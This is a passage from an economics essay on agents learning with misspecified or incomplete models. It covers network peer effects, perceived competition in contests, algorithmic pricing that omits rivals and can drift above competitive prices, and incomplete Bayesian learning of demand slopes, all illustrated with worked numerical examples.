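Real people seem to behave more like the second person. In the experiment in *The friendship paradox* (2026), some participants saw only their neighbours' actions and others saw everyone's. In the first ten rounds, those with local information chose close to the best response to their neighbours, and those with full information chose close to the best response to everyone. Average actions were higher with local information at every number of connections, in every phase of the experiment and in both networks. Participants whose neighbours had more connections also chose higher actions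 than those whose neighbours had fewer. This suggests that they didn't learn to discount what they saw. Other participants then saw these inflated actions, which pushed activity up further. *Network Beliefs and Behavior with Peer Effects* (2023) finds in theory that giving too much weight to well-connected neighbours also widens the differences between people's actions.

Some agents have no chance to refit because they must commit to a plan in advance. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, give the example of an autonomous racing car, whose engineers have to work out how it will defend and overtake before race day. Each agent computes the Nash equilibrium of the game as it understands it and plays its own part. The game-to-real gap is the cost the agent actually incurs minus the cost it predicted. In the linear-quadratic game, an agent who knows its own payoff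 function can write this gap in terms of its aggregate:

gap = own action × (predicted aggregate − actual aggregate)

For example, suppose the middle agent in the line thinks that agent 1's α is 0.15, while the end agents know that every α is 0.1. The middle agent plays 0.1630 and predicts an aggregate of 0.0630, but the end agents play 0.1304 and the aggregate is only 0.0522. The middle agent's payoff is therefore 0.0018, or 13%, lower than it predicted. Playing its best reply to 0.0522 would have earned it only 0.00006 more, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from predicting a payoff that was never available. The shortfall still matters to an agent deciding whether to enter the race.

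Ferguson and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large even when the agents' models are almost identical, if feedback through the network is nearly strong enough to make actions grow without bound. For example, if two linked agents each have an α of 0.1 but the first thinks the second's α is 0.11, the gap is 0.0003 with links of 0.2 and 5.2 with links of 0.99. The theorem concerns the absolute size of the gap. As a share of the predicted payoff, the gap in this example rises only from 3% to 9%, because payoffs are also far larger with the stronger links.

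The size of the gap also depends on whom the agent is wrong about, and a mistake about the most central agent doesn't always produce the largest gap. In a ten-agent example from Ferguson and colleagues, agent 4 overestimates another agent's equivalent of α by 1. Agent 4's cost is 3.111 higher than predicted if the mistake concerns agent 5, who has the highest Bonacich centrality, and 3.783 higher if it concerns agent 3, who is less central. The difference depends on how strongly the misjudged agent affects the particular agents whose actions matter to agent 4. If someone can investigate only one other agent, the most central is therefore not necessarily the best choice.

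### One coefficient for several situations

Even a coefficient that can take any value may fail if a single value has to fit several situations. Suppose an agent has an α of 1 and two neighbours, each with a weight of 0.2. It watches one neighbour, who always plays 1, and ignores the other, who plays 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The true aggregate is 0.2 or 0.4, but the watched neighbour's action is the same in both cases. The best-fitting coefficient is 0.3, so the agent always plays 1.3, although the best action is 1.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

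The agent loses 0.005 each time, but this loss depends on how often each situation occurs. If the ignored neighbour is active 90% of the time, the agent fits 0.38 and plays 1.38. It then does very well on most days but loses 0.016 on the days when that neighbour is inactive.

The model is responsible for this only if the agent could have found out what the second neighbour was doing and didn't think it worthwhile. If the agent has to act before it can find out, it can do no better than play 1.3, even with the correct model.

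The error is clearer when the agent has all the information it needs. Suppose the ignored neighbour always plays 1, while the watched neighbour plays 1 or 2 equally often and the agent sees which before acting. The aggregate is then 0.4 or 0.6. The agent's model makes the aggregate proportional to the watched action, and the best-fitting coefficient is 0.32. The agent therefore plays 1.32 when the watched neighbour plays 1, where 1.4 would be best, and 1.64 when the watched neighbour plays 2, where 1.6 would be best. It does too little in the first case and too much in the second because it attributes the ignored neighbour's constant contribution to the watched neighbour. Adding a constant to the model would remove the error, since 0.2 plus 0.2 times the watched action fits both cases.

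The local model is still the better of the two simple models. An agent with the constant model would expect 0.5 every time and play 1.5, losing 0.005 on average, while an agent with the local model loses 0.002. The two models were equally good at rest, so an agent could not have learned then which would work better later.

Economists had described this kind of averaging before they connected it to statistics. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo trace to work by Philippe Jehiel and co-authors, people sort situations into a few classes and form one expectation for each class. The expectation must be right on average within the class but can be wrong in every situation. For example, if the true value is 0.2 and 0.4 equally often, people expect 0.3, which is never the true value.

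### When the agent's own action is part of the total

An agent can also forecast its aggregate perfectly and still choose the wrong action, if it misjudges how its own action affects that aggregate. Suppose the middle agent in the line explains its aggregate by the average action of all three agents, itself included, and takes into account that doing more raises that average. It settles on a coefficient of 0.364 and plays 0.1753. It correctly expects an aggregate of 0.0540, but the best reply to that is 0.1540. The agent does too much because it believes that each extra unit will raise its own aggregate by 0.121, when the immediate effect is zero. If it had used the same average but treated it as given, it would have played 0.1522, as in the Nash equilibrium.

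*Perceived Competition in Networks* (Bochet, Faure and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory of agents who know of only some of their rivals and believe there are no others. In its main example, agents compete for shares of a prize V in a Tullock contest, where each unit of effort costs c and each agent's share of the prize equals its share of everyone's total effort. An agent infers the size of the prize from its own winnings and the efforts of the rivals it knows. If it supplies a third of the effort it can see and wins 15, it concludes that the prize is 45.

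This inference always makes the agent's forecast of its winnings correct, but it gives the wrong answer about extra effort. In reality, one more unit of effort earns

(V / total effort) × the share of total effort that comes from others

The agent replaces the last term with others' share of the effort it sees. If it knows of few rivals, it thinks that it already has most of a small prize and that working harder would mainly take winnings from itself, so it works too little. Bochet and colleagues show that the outcome matches the Nash equilibrium only if every agent knows about all the others.

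The paper's example has six agents. Agents 4, 5 and 6 know only about each other. Agents 1, 2 and 3 know about each other, but agent 1 also knows about agent 6, and agent 2 about agents 4 and 6. The prize is 90, the cost of effort is 1, and everyone starts with an effort of 10 and wins 15. Agent 2 sees four rivals and infers a prize of 75, while agents 4, 5 and 6 each see two and infer a prize of 45. If every agent then chooses the effort that looks best to it, agent 2 raises its effort to 14.8 and agent 1 to 12.4, while the others stay at 10. This lowers the winnings of agents 4, 5 and 6, who can't see why. They conclude that the prize has shrunk and cut their effort to 8.3 in the next round. Eventually they stop making any effort, and agents 1, 2 and 3 share the whole prize.

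| Who knows about whom | Agent 1's effort | Agent 2's effort | Agent 3's effort | Effort of agents 4, 5 and 6 (each) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows about everyone (Nash) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| As described | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| The same, but agents 1 and 2 don't know about each other | 10 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 60 |

In the middle row, agents 1, 2 and 3 each earn 10 after costs, compared with 2.5 in the Nash equilibrium. Any one of agents 4, 5 and 6 could earn 3 by returning with an effort of 13.5. None does, because each wins nothing and sees its only known rivals win nothing, so as far as it can tell there is no prize. This resembles the inactivity trap that Battigalli and colleagues describe. Bochet and colleagues treat their equilibrium as a special case of self-confirming equilibrium.

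The bottom row shows how much can depend on a single relationship. When agents 1 and 2 don't know about each other, they compete less hard, which leaves enough for the other three to stay in the contest. Here all six agents earn more than in the Nash equilibrium because they waste less effort fighting over a fixed prize. In *Perceived Competition*, Bochet, Faure and colleagues (2025) call payoff differences that arise purely from such misperceptions "perceived competition rents". For example, agent 2 earns 7 and agent 4 earns 4, although all six agents have the same abilities and costs.

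The theory also implies that removing a leading competitor can backfire. If the authorities remove agent 1 from the original contest, agents 2 and 3 settle at efforts of 16 and 8, agents 4, 5 and 6 return with 12 each, and total effort is still 60. If effort means crime, arresting one offender leads three others to resume offending.

As evidence that people see competition this way, Bochet and colleagues offer descriptive data on 700 street-food vendors in Kolkata, who regard competition as local and don't always name each other as rivals. The data support the assumption about whom people notice, but they don't show that vendors draw the conclusions about market size that the theory requires. A vendor who has worked the same street for years might well suspect that there are others nearby.

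## Models that leave out competitors: pricing from one's own sales

The street vendors in Kolkata know about at least some of their rivals, but many firms set prices using a model in which sales depend only on the firm's own price and on chance. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, credit Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green with an early general treatment of such mistakes. In 1973 Arrow and Green distinguished the game people are playing from the one they think they are playing, but did not show that an equilibrium exists or that people would reach one by learning.

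Two years later, Alan Kirman studied the learning itself in a market with two firms. Each firm estimates how its sales respond to its own price, sets the price that should maximise its next profit, observes its sales, and estimates again. Neither accounts for the other's price, although that price also affects its sales. According to *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004), Kirman found that the firms may not reach the equilibrium of the true market, and that where they end up may then depend on where they started. Kirman wrote in 1983 that in such a market "the model learns from the agents", because their mistaken beliefs affect the outcome.

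People who set prices had some reason to hope that a model fitted to their own sales might account for competition even if it left competitors out, because those sales came from a market with competitors. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined this conjecture for two sellers. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate, prices can reach the Nash equilibrium, or the level the sellers would choose if they cooperated, or many other values that depend on the initial conditions.

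### How a missing rival changes the estimated slope

Suppose firm i's true sales are

q_i = A − b p_i + c p_j

where p_i is its own price, p_j is its rival's, and b is larger than c. There are no costs, so profit is price times sales. This is a linear-quadratic game in which the action is a price and the aggregate is c p_j. Unlike the platform user, the firm must also estimate the effect of its own action, b.

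It does so by fitting a line, q_i = k − v p_i, to its past prices and sales. Suppose that in those records the rival's price was higher by ρ, on average, for each unit that the firm's own price was higher. Raising its own price by 1 then seemed to cost the firm b sales directly and bring back cρ sales through the rival. The line has no place for the rival, so the estimated slope combines the two effects:

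v = b − cρ

Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. If the two prices rose and fell together, customers look less sensitive to the firm's price than they are.

The best price on the fitted line is k/(2v). Once prices settle, the line must also predict sales correctly, so k = q + vp. Putting these together gives vp = q. If both firms charge the same price p, each sells A − (b − c)p, and therefore

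p = A / (2b − c − cρ)

With A = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, the resting price is 10/(3 − ρ):

| ρ | Estimated slope | Resting price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Most a firm could earn by changing only its own price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 18.75 | 19.53 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 (Nash) | 6.67 | 22.22 | 22.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 24.00 | 24.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 (joint monopoly) | 5.00 | 25.00 | 28.13 |

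At a price of 5, the firms earn as much as a cartel could. Either firm could earn 28.13 by cutting its price to 3.75 while the other stayed at 5. But each firm's fitted line, q = 10 − p, predicts a profit of 23.44 at 3.75, less than it earns at 5, so neither firm has a reason to cut its price.

A very short history can be enough to fix the price. In this one there is no noise:

| Period | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's sales | Firm 2's sales |
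|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 and after | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

After period 3, each firm's best-fitting line is q = 12 − 1.5p. Each charges 4, expects to sell 6 and does sell 6, so its estimates never change. If both firms had instead charged 5, then 4, then 3, each would have fitted q = 10 − p exactly and charged 5 forever.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) point out in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that Cooper and colleagues use constructed histories of this kind to prove their result for firms that estimate both the intercept and the slope. The proof shows which prices can last, but not which ones firms are likely to reach from an ordinary start.

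### Prices that confirm themselves

Once prices stop changing, each firm keeps observing the same price p and quantity q, so any demand line through that point fits its new data. The firm keeps its price as long as its line also makes that price look best, which requires a slope of −q/p and an intercept of 2q. Each firm has such a line at every pair of prices where both sell something. For example, if both charge 8, each sells 2, and the line q = 4 − 0.25p predicts those sales and makes 8 the best price. Each earns 16, much less than in the Nash equilibrium.

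Brousseau and Kirman called these outcomes self-sustaining equilibria, and they work like the self-confirming equilibria described earlier. Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra (2013), in *Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules*, prove a version for any number of firms and a curved demand function. When each unit costs something to make, the slope that sustains a price is sales divided by the profit per unit.

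Once prices stop moving, the firm stays wrong because it can't identify the slope from its data, not because its model leaves out the rival. While the rival's price stays at 4, the firm's true sales are 14 − 2p, which is one of the straight lines the firm considers. The firm can't tell it from 12 − 1.5p because it sees sales at only one price, where both lines give the same sales. The misspecified model produces the wrong slope earlier, while prices are still moving.

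Firms that learn from data can't reach every self-sustaining price. When ρ is the same for both firms, it equals the correlation between their prices and must lie between −1 and 1, so the resting price in the example must lie between 2.50 and 5. A price of 8 would require a belief that didn't come from the data. Anufriev and colleagues report that Kirman worked out the set of prices that two firms with linear demand can reach by learning and found it smaller than the set of self-sustaining prices.

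The reachable set is still large. When Anufriev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of firms from random starting prices, nearly all pairs ended at self-sustaining prices, scattered over a wide area. In a typical run with ten firms, final prices ranged from 16.3 to 19.6, compared with a Nash price of 17.8. Every firm in that run earned slightly more than its Nash profit.

Brousseau and Kirman showed that this kind of learning doesn't converge in general, so such firms may never stop changing their prices. The changes do become small, because each new observation counts for less as a firm's record grows. A market can therefore look settled mainly because its firms have long records.

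The trouble comes from estimating the slope, so firms that know the true slope of their profit at the current price avoid it. Anufriev and colleagues also study firms of this kind, which move their price in the direction that raises profit. They prove that the Nash equilibrium, the only point where such firms stop adjusting, is locally stable if the price steps are small enough. When firms in their simulations could switch methods, however, some markets never settled on one. Firms that followed the slope typically earned more while their prices were stable, which attracted others to the method. When too many firms used it, prices became unstable and firms went back to fitting lines.

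### An agent that learns its effect on the market price

An agent can do worse with a model of how others respond than without one. *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning* (Michael Wellman and Junling Hu, 1998) simulates an economy in which agents trade goods and prices adjust until supply equals demand. Most agents are competitive, meaning they treat prices as given. One agent instead learns a model in which the price depends linearly on how much that agent wants to buy or sell. It never observes the other agents' individual trades, so the price is its only evidence of how they respond.

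Wellman and Hu found that the system reliably settled into what they call a conjectural equilibrium, which is self-confirming in the sense used earlier. But the outcome depended heavily on what the learner initially believed, because its actions tended to produce the prices it expected. With some initial beliefs it did better than if it had treated prices as given, and with others it did worse.

A simplified example with one good shows when a model of this kind is harmful. Suppose a buyer values z units at 8z − z²/2, and the true price is 2 + 0.5z. The buyer believes that each extra unit raises the price by some fixed amount and adjusts only the model's intercept until the model predicts the observed price.

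| Believed effect of one unit on the price | Units bought | Price expected and paid | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (treats the price as given) | 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 (true) | 3 | 3.50 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.20 | 8.64 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 6.75 |

Modelling its effect on the price helps the buyer as long as the effect it assumes is less than three times the true one. Beyond that, it buys so little that it would do better to ignore its influence. The price it pays matches its forecast in every row.

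### Where the correlation comes from

The formula for the resting price doesn't determine ρ, and for a long time economists assumed a value for it. In a conjectural variations equilibrium, an idea that goes back to Arthur Bowley in 1924, each firm conjectures how much its rivals' prices will change when it changes its own, and it chooses the best price given that conjecture. A conjecture of zero gives the Nash equilibrium. The usual criticism is that the conjectures are psychological assumptions that needn't match how rivals really respond. In 1981 Timothy Bresnahan proposed allowing only conjectures that match the rivals' true responses.

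Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, derive the conjectures from the way firms run experiments. Each seller varies its price slightly around a central value for a batch of periods, fits a line to the resulting sales, and moves its central price part of the way towards the price that looks best given that line. If a seller can't see a rival's price, and the rival's experiments are correlated with its own, the estimated slope has the bias derived above. Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to the conjectural variations equilibrium in which the conjecture equals this bias, even though the sellers hold no conjecture about each other and needn't know that they have rivals. In the two-firm example, experiments of equal size with a correlation of 0.5 lead to a price of 4.

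Roughly, the conditions require that rivals' prices and the conjectures have weak effects compared with a seller's own price, and that demand isn't too curved. Sellers reach the Nash equilibrium if they experiment independently or if they can all see every price.

Seeing only some of the prices can have odd effects. Suppose two small sellers both watch a large one but not each other. Each one's experiments have a correlation of 0.8 with the large seller's and 0.4 with the other small seller's. Each small seller's regression already includes the large seller's price, so what matters is how the two small sellers' prices move together once the large seller's is held constant. That coefficient is

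(0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.67

Each small seller therefore prices as if the other would cut its price whenever the first raised its own, even though their experiments are positively correlated. Light and Wang show that this can lead to prices below the Nash level.

Separate firms could run correlated experiments without meaning to. Light and Wang note that Amazon limits how often sellers' software may contact it, which encourages sellers to update prices in batches, and that repricing services reset many sellers' prices at night. Sales events such as Black Friday also move many prices at once. These facts suggest that prices often change at the same time, but they don't show how strongly the experiments are correlated.

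Baek and colleagues show that the correlation can arise even when firms experiment independently. In their model, each firm first charges random prices around its own average. It then stops experimenting and, in every period, charges the price that appears best according to a line fitted to its whole history.

In the two-firm example, suppose the firms try the prices 3.5 and 4.5 in all four combinations. Their prices are uncorrelated, so each firm correctly estimates a slope of 2. Each fits q = 14 − 2p and charges 3.5, which is the best reply to the rival's average of 4. Both prices are now below their past averages, so adding this period to the records raises ρ to 0.17, and the next price is 3.61. The following prices are 3.64 and 3.66. Without noise in demand, prices settle near 3.70, 11% above the Nash price, with ρ close to 0.3.

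Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above Nash if all firms want to move their prices in the same direction after exploring. This happens when every firm's average exploratory price is above its best reply to the others' average, or when every firm's is below it. In the example, averages of 4 and 4.5 meet this condition, but averages of 3 and 5 don't, because the first firm would raise its price and the second would lower it. With two firms, the condition covers more than a quarter of all feasible pairs of averages. For other pairs, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the first round ends above Nash, but it implies that the new prices fall inside the region that meets the condition or on its edge. If they fall inside and the firms explore again around them, the second round takes prices above Nash.

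When all firms explore around the same average, and do so with very little random variation, a further theorem gives the final price:

- If the average is between the Nash and monopoly prices, prices stay at that average.
- If it is below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, prices go to the monopoly price (or to the highest price allowed, if that is lower).

So firms that start with prices that are too low can end up charging cartel prices. Their prices rise a long way together, and this joint movement outweighs the small independent variation they began with. When the independent variation is larger, the final price is closer to the Nash price.

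These theorems assume identical firms, linear demand and long periods of both exploring and optimising. Baek and colleagues use simulations to go beyond these assumptions. When two firms explored around an average just below the Nash price, prices stayed near Nash in about a quarter of 2,500 simulated markets and ended close to the monopoly price in the rest. They also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston with a more realistic model of demand. The median rent ended above Nash for most of the starting averages they tried. In separate runs that started 20% below or above Nash, rents were already above Nash after five periods of optimising. The simulations take the rents observed in Boston to be the Nash equilibrium, so they can't show whether real landlords charge more than competitive rents.

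Much of the earlier worry about pricing algorithms concerned programs that learn to punish rivals for cutting prices. The firms in Baek and colleagues' model don't observe or punish each other, and a regulator looking for threats or messages between them would find none.

### What changes if firms keep experimenting

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reach a less alarming conclusion. They call a seller "oblivious" if its model includes only its own price and "informed" if it includes every seller's price. Sellers of both kinds keep adding independent random changes to the price that looks best, and they estimate demand from their whole history, weighting every period equally.

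If the random changes shrink fast enough, oblivious sellers can still end up almost anywhere in a range. Wu and Zeevi prove that average prices then converge, as long as the total variation in each seller's price keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of periods. The limit differs from one run to the next, and the theorem doesn't determine how likely each limit is. In simulations of two sellers whose random changes shrank at the same rate, most pairs settled above Nash prices. When one seller's changes shrank much more slowly than the other's, prices clustered around Nash.

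A seller that experiments more than its rival gets a better estimate, because less of the variation in its own price coincides with the rival's. Suppose the correlation between two firms' prices is 0.87, but firm 2's price has three times the variance of firm 1's. On average, firm 2's price moves by 1.5 for each unit of firm 1's, while firm 1's moves by only 0.5 for each unit of firm 2's. The true slope of demand is 2, but firm 1 estimates 0.5 and firm 2 estimates 1.5. Their prices settle at 5.81 for firm 1 and 4.52 for firm 2. Firm 1 earns 16.9, less than in the Nash equilibrium, and firm 2 earns 30.6.

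Wu and Zeevi prove that if one seller's price variation grows faster than everyone else's, that seller ends up playing its best reply, provided the correct values are within the limits it allows for its estimates. The others generally keep earning less than they would with their best replies. Wu and Zeevi argue that this gives each seller an incentive to experiment more than its rivals, until all of them experiment at a constant rate forever, but they don't prove that sellers would behave this way.

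Wu and Zeevi prove that if oblivious sellers keep experimenting at a constant rate, the prices around which they experiment converge to the Nash equilibrium. The proof requires the experiments to be strong compared with the sellers' effects on each other. This requirement seems much stricter than necessary, since all 18 markets that Wu and Zeevi simulated violated it by a factor of at least ten and still moved towards Nash. The experiments also cost each firm b times the variance of its random price changes in every period. In the example, changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 would cost each firm 0.08 per period out of a profit of 22.22.

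Informed sellers can experiment less over time and still learn the true demand. Wu and Zeevi prove that, under further conditions, these sellers earn the Nash profit on average, whether their rivals are informed or oblivious. They conclude that every seller does best to include its competitors' prices in its model, and that leaving them out doesn't reliably lead to high prices.

That conclusion depends on what two oblivious sellers would otherwise do. Wu and Zeevi assume in their comparison that such sellers experiment forever, so each earns the Nash profit minus the cost of experimenting. Two sellers stuck at a price of 4 would each earn 24, more than informed sellers earn at the Nash equilibrium. Whether they would stay there depends on whether either thinks to experiment more.

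### Why the results differ

All three papers find the same bias in the estimated slope, but their results differ because the sellers they model have different sources of price variation and use different parts of their records.

| Sellers' experiments | Records used | Where prices end | What the researchers prove | What they only simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, then stop (Baek and colleagues) | Whole history | Above Nash from many starting points | Prices end above Nash if all firms first move the same way | Boston rents, short histories |
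| Continue, correlated, some rivals unseen (Light and Wang) | Latest batch | Above or below Nash, depending on who sees whom | Convergence to a conjectural variations equilibrium | None of the results above |
| Continue independently but fade (Wu and Zeevi) | Whole history | Different in each run | Average prices converge | Which prices are common |
| Continue independently at a constant rate (Wu and Zeevi) | Whole history | Nash | Convergence if experiments are strong enough | Convergence when they are weaker |

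In the example with a final price near 3.70, the initial experiments contribute 1 to the sum of squared deviations in each firm's price, and the later joint movement contributes about 0.4. Because the firms have stopped experimenting, the joint movement's share of total variation doesn't fall back, and the correlation ρ stays near 0.3. If the firms had instead kept making independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.2, those changes would have contributed about 400 after 10,000 periods, compared with one or two from the joint movement. The correlation would be close to zero, and the price would be within 1% of Nash.

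Independent experiments that shrink are enough for Light and Wang's sellers to reach Nash but not for Wu and Zeevi's, because the two groups of sellers learn from different records. Light and Wang's sellers use only the latest batch, during which their central prices don't move. All the price variation in that batch comes from the experiments, so even small ones give an unbiased slope if they are independent and the batch is long enough. Wu and Zeevi's sellers also use old records, in which prices drifted together as everyone learned, and shrinking experiments may never outweigh that drift. Discarding old records wouldn't help Baek and colleagues' firms in the same way, because they no longer experiment. Once their prices settle, their recent records contain only one price, which isn't enough to estimate a slope.

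## Incomplete learning with a correct model

The firms in the last section learned the wrong slope partly because their models left out their rivals. A seller with no rivals and a correct model can also learn the wrong slope. Economists call it incomplete learning when beliefs converge to something false even though the learner's initial hypotheses included the truth.

Such a belief can last in a self-confirming equilibrium, but an open-minded learner might never arrive at it. A learner who is still unsure tries different actions, and the results might reveal the truth before the learner settles on one action. Economists have studied whether this happens since the 1970s.

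### Prices that carry no information

The first answer came from Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates, and here each lever is a price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise the result as showing that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices, and plans as well as possible for the long run, still isn't certain to learn what demand is like. If the better price does badly by chance in its first few trials, the seller can reasonably decide that testing it further would cost more than it is worth, and all later data are then about the other price.

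A seller who can charge any price has more ways to experiment, but *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) shows that even this seller can stop learning too early. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) studies the problem in general. Under broad conditions the learner's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth, and in some cases a learner who follows the best plan never finds it.

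McLennan's seller knows that demand follows one of two straight lines. Harrison and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 on the first line and 1.33 on the second. At a price of 1, both lines give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller cannot learn from sales at that price which line is true. Suppose the seller believes the second line has a probability of two thirds. The price that maximises expected revenue is then exactly 1, so the seller charges 1, the belief stays the same, and the seller charges 1 again. Revenue is 0.5 per customer. If the seller knew the true line, it would be 0.544 on the first line or 0.533 on the second.

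A seller's belief is unlikely to start at exactly two thirds, but it can drift there. When the belief is close, each sale multiplies its distance from two thirds by about 1.16 and each refusal by about 0.84. Sales and refusals are almost equally likely, and one of each leaves 97% of the distance, so the distance tends to shrink. Harrison and colleagues find that sellers who always charge the price that currently looks best often get stuck this way.

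This seller has only one price to avoid. When the intercept and slope of demand could be anything, a seller who always charges the same price learns nothing about the slope, whatever that price is.

### Learning an intercept and a slope

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a learner who observes

outcome = k + b × a + noise

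The action a could be a firm's spending on advertising, and the outcome its sales. The firm knows the equation is correct but doesn't know the intercept k or the slope b. Its initial belief about them is a normal distribution, which rules out no values. After each outcome, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule and uses the updated belief to choose its next action. Its current estimates of k and b are k̂ and b̂.

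Suppose that k and b are both 10, that advertising costs a²/2, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A firm that cares only about the current period then chooses a = b̂. If it knew the true value of b, it would choose a = 10, sell 110 on average and earn 60.

But suppose the firm's estimates are 26 and 8. It chooses 8 and expects to sell 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. True average sales are 10 + 10 × 8, which is also 90. The firm earns 58, as expected, and thinks that an action of 10 would earn only 56. As long as it plays 8, its sales are consistent with its estimates.

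| Estimated intercept | Estimated slope | Action | Average outcome, expected and true | Payoff | Payoff it expects from an action of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 47.5 | 35 |
| 26 | 8 | 8 | 90 | 58 | 56 |
| 10 (true) | 10 (true) | 10 | 110 | 60 | 60 |
| −14 | 12 | 12 | 130 | 58 | 56 |

Every pair of estimates with k̂ = 10 + 10b̂ − b̂² is likewise a Berk–Nash equilibrium of a correct model, and the firm's loss in each is half its squared error about the slope.

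The platform user who couldn't separate local from global effects has the same problem, with the global term as the intercept and the local aggregate as the slope. One different action could expose that user's error only because the payoff contained no noise. With noise, the user needs a lot of variation, all of which must come from their own actions.

### Why the variation runs out

The precision of the firm's belief about the slope is one divided by its variance. Call it P. Kaji and colleagues show that after t periods

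P = initial precision + sum over past periods of (action − average action)²

where the average and the sum also include some imaginary earlier observations that stand for the initial belief. This is the rank condition again, in a form that allows for noise: actions that are all the same add nothing.

With probability one, the firm learns the truth if and only if P grows without limit. Otherwise, its slope estimate converges to a wrong number and its actions converge to a single action, whose average outcome it predicts correctly.

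A firm's actions can keep changing and still vary too little for it to learn. If the action in period t differs from the average of the earlier ones by 1/√t, the sum of the squared differences reaches about 14 after a million periods and grows without limit. If the difference is 1/t, the sum never exceeds 1.65.

A firm that follows its beliefs tends to stop varying its action too soon. Suppose P is 4 and the firm's action is 0.1 above its past average. If sales turn out 1 higher than predicted, the slope estimate rises by about 0.1/4 = 0.025, and so does the next action. If the action were only 0.01 above average, the same surprise would raise the estimate by 0.0025, because the firm would attribute nearly all of it to the intercept. A small gap between the action and its average therefore leads to a small revision of the slope estimate and a small change in the next action.

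Each period multiplies the gap by roughly 1 + surprise/P. If P is 4, a surprise of +1 multiplies it by 1.25 and a surprise of −1 by 0.75. These factors average 1, but one surprise of each kind leaves about 94% of the gap. The gap therefore shrinks in most histories and becomes large in a few lucky ones.

Any variation also raises P, and the gap shrinks more slowly when P is higher. When P is 40, one positive and one negative surprise together leave 99.94% of the gap. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gap still shrinks fast enough to keep P finite, so learning remains incomplete.

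The firm with estimates of 26 and 8 keeps receiving evidence against them. At an action of 8.1, it expects to sell 90.8 but sells 91 on average. This difference of 0.2 is hard to detect with noise of 1, and it disappears as the action returns to 8. How much the firm learns depends on the total amount of such evidence, which can be too small to change its estimates much.

### What the theorem covers

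The argument needs the action to respond to the right kind of change in beliefs. Let h(k̂, b̂) be the action the learner would take if it were certain of those values. The transversality condition is

∂h/∂b̂ ≠ h × ∂h/∂k̂

In words, the learner's action must change when it revises its slope estimate but its forecast at the current action stays the same. For example, if the advertiser's estimates changed from (26, 8) to (18, 9), it would still expect to sell 90 at an action of 8, so data from that action could not distinguish the two pairs. Its preferred action, however, would move from 8 to 9. The advertiser's rule is h = b̂, so the left side is 1, the right side is 0 and the condition holds.

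The theorem assumes normal noise, a normal initial belief and a learner that chooses its action from its current belief by a fixed rule. A pair of true values is regular in either of two cases. In the first, the action varies smoothly with beliefs close to certainty of that pair, and the transversality condition holds there. In the second, the action is the same for all such beliefs, as when a firm would spend up to a fixed cap. Under the initial belief, the probability that the true pair is regular and the learner learns it completely is zero. For almost every regular pair, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one.

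"Almost every" allows exceptions with total area zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee failure at any particular pair, such as (10, 10). For the advertiser, every pair is regular unless the true slope equals an endpoint of the range of possible actions.

This conclusion is stronger than most earlier results. For instance, *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) shows that a learner who treats its latest estimate as exact can converge to a wrong value with positive probability. Kaji and colleagues show that this happens with probability one for many kinds of decision rule. The rule can be a rule of thumb, such as spending a base amount plus some multiple of the estimated return, or a monopolist's pricing rule. If demand is 1 − p and production costs nothing, a monopolist who thinks demand is 1.2 − 1.5p charges 0.4, sells 0.6 as expected, and earns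 0.24 instead of the maximum 0.25.

The result also implies that when nearly all pairs are regular, a learner that knows the theorem is certain, before it starts, that its slope estimate will end up wrong.

I think this is less bad than it sounds. The theorem rules out perfect knowledge but doesn't establish how wrong the estimate is, so even an estimate of 9.99 counts as a failure. The learner also remains somewhat uncertain about its estimate because P is finite. If P stopped at 100, the standard deviation of its belief about the slope would be 0.1, and the advertiser's expected loss would be 0.005 out of 60. The size of the loss depends on how early the variation dies out.

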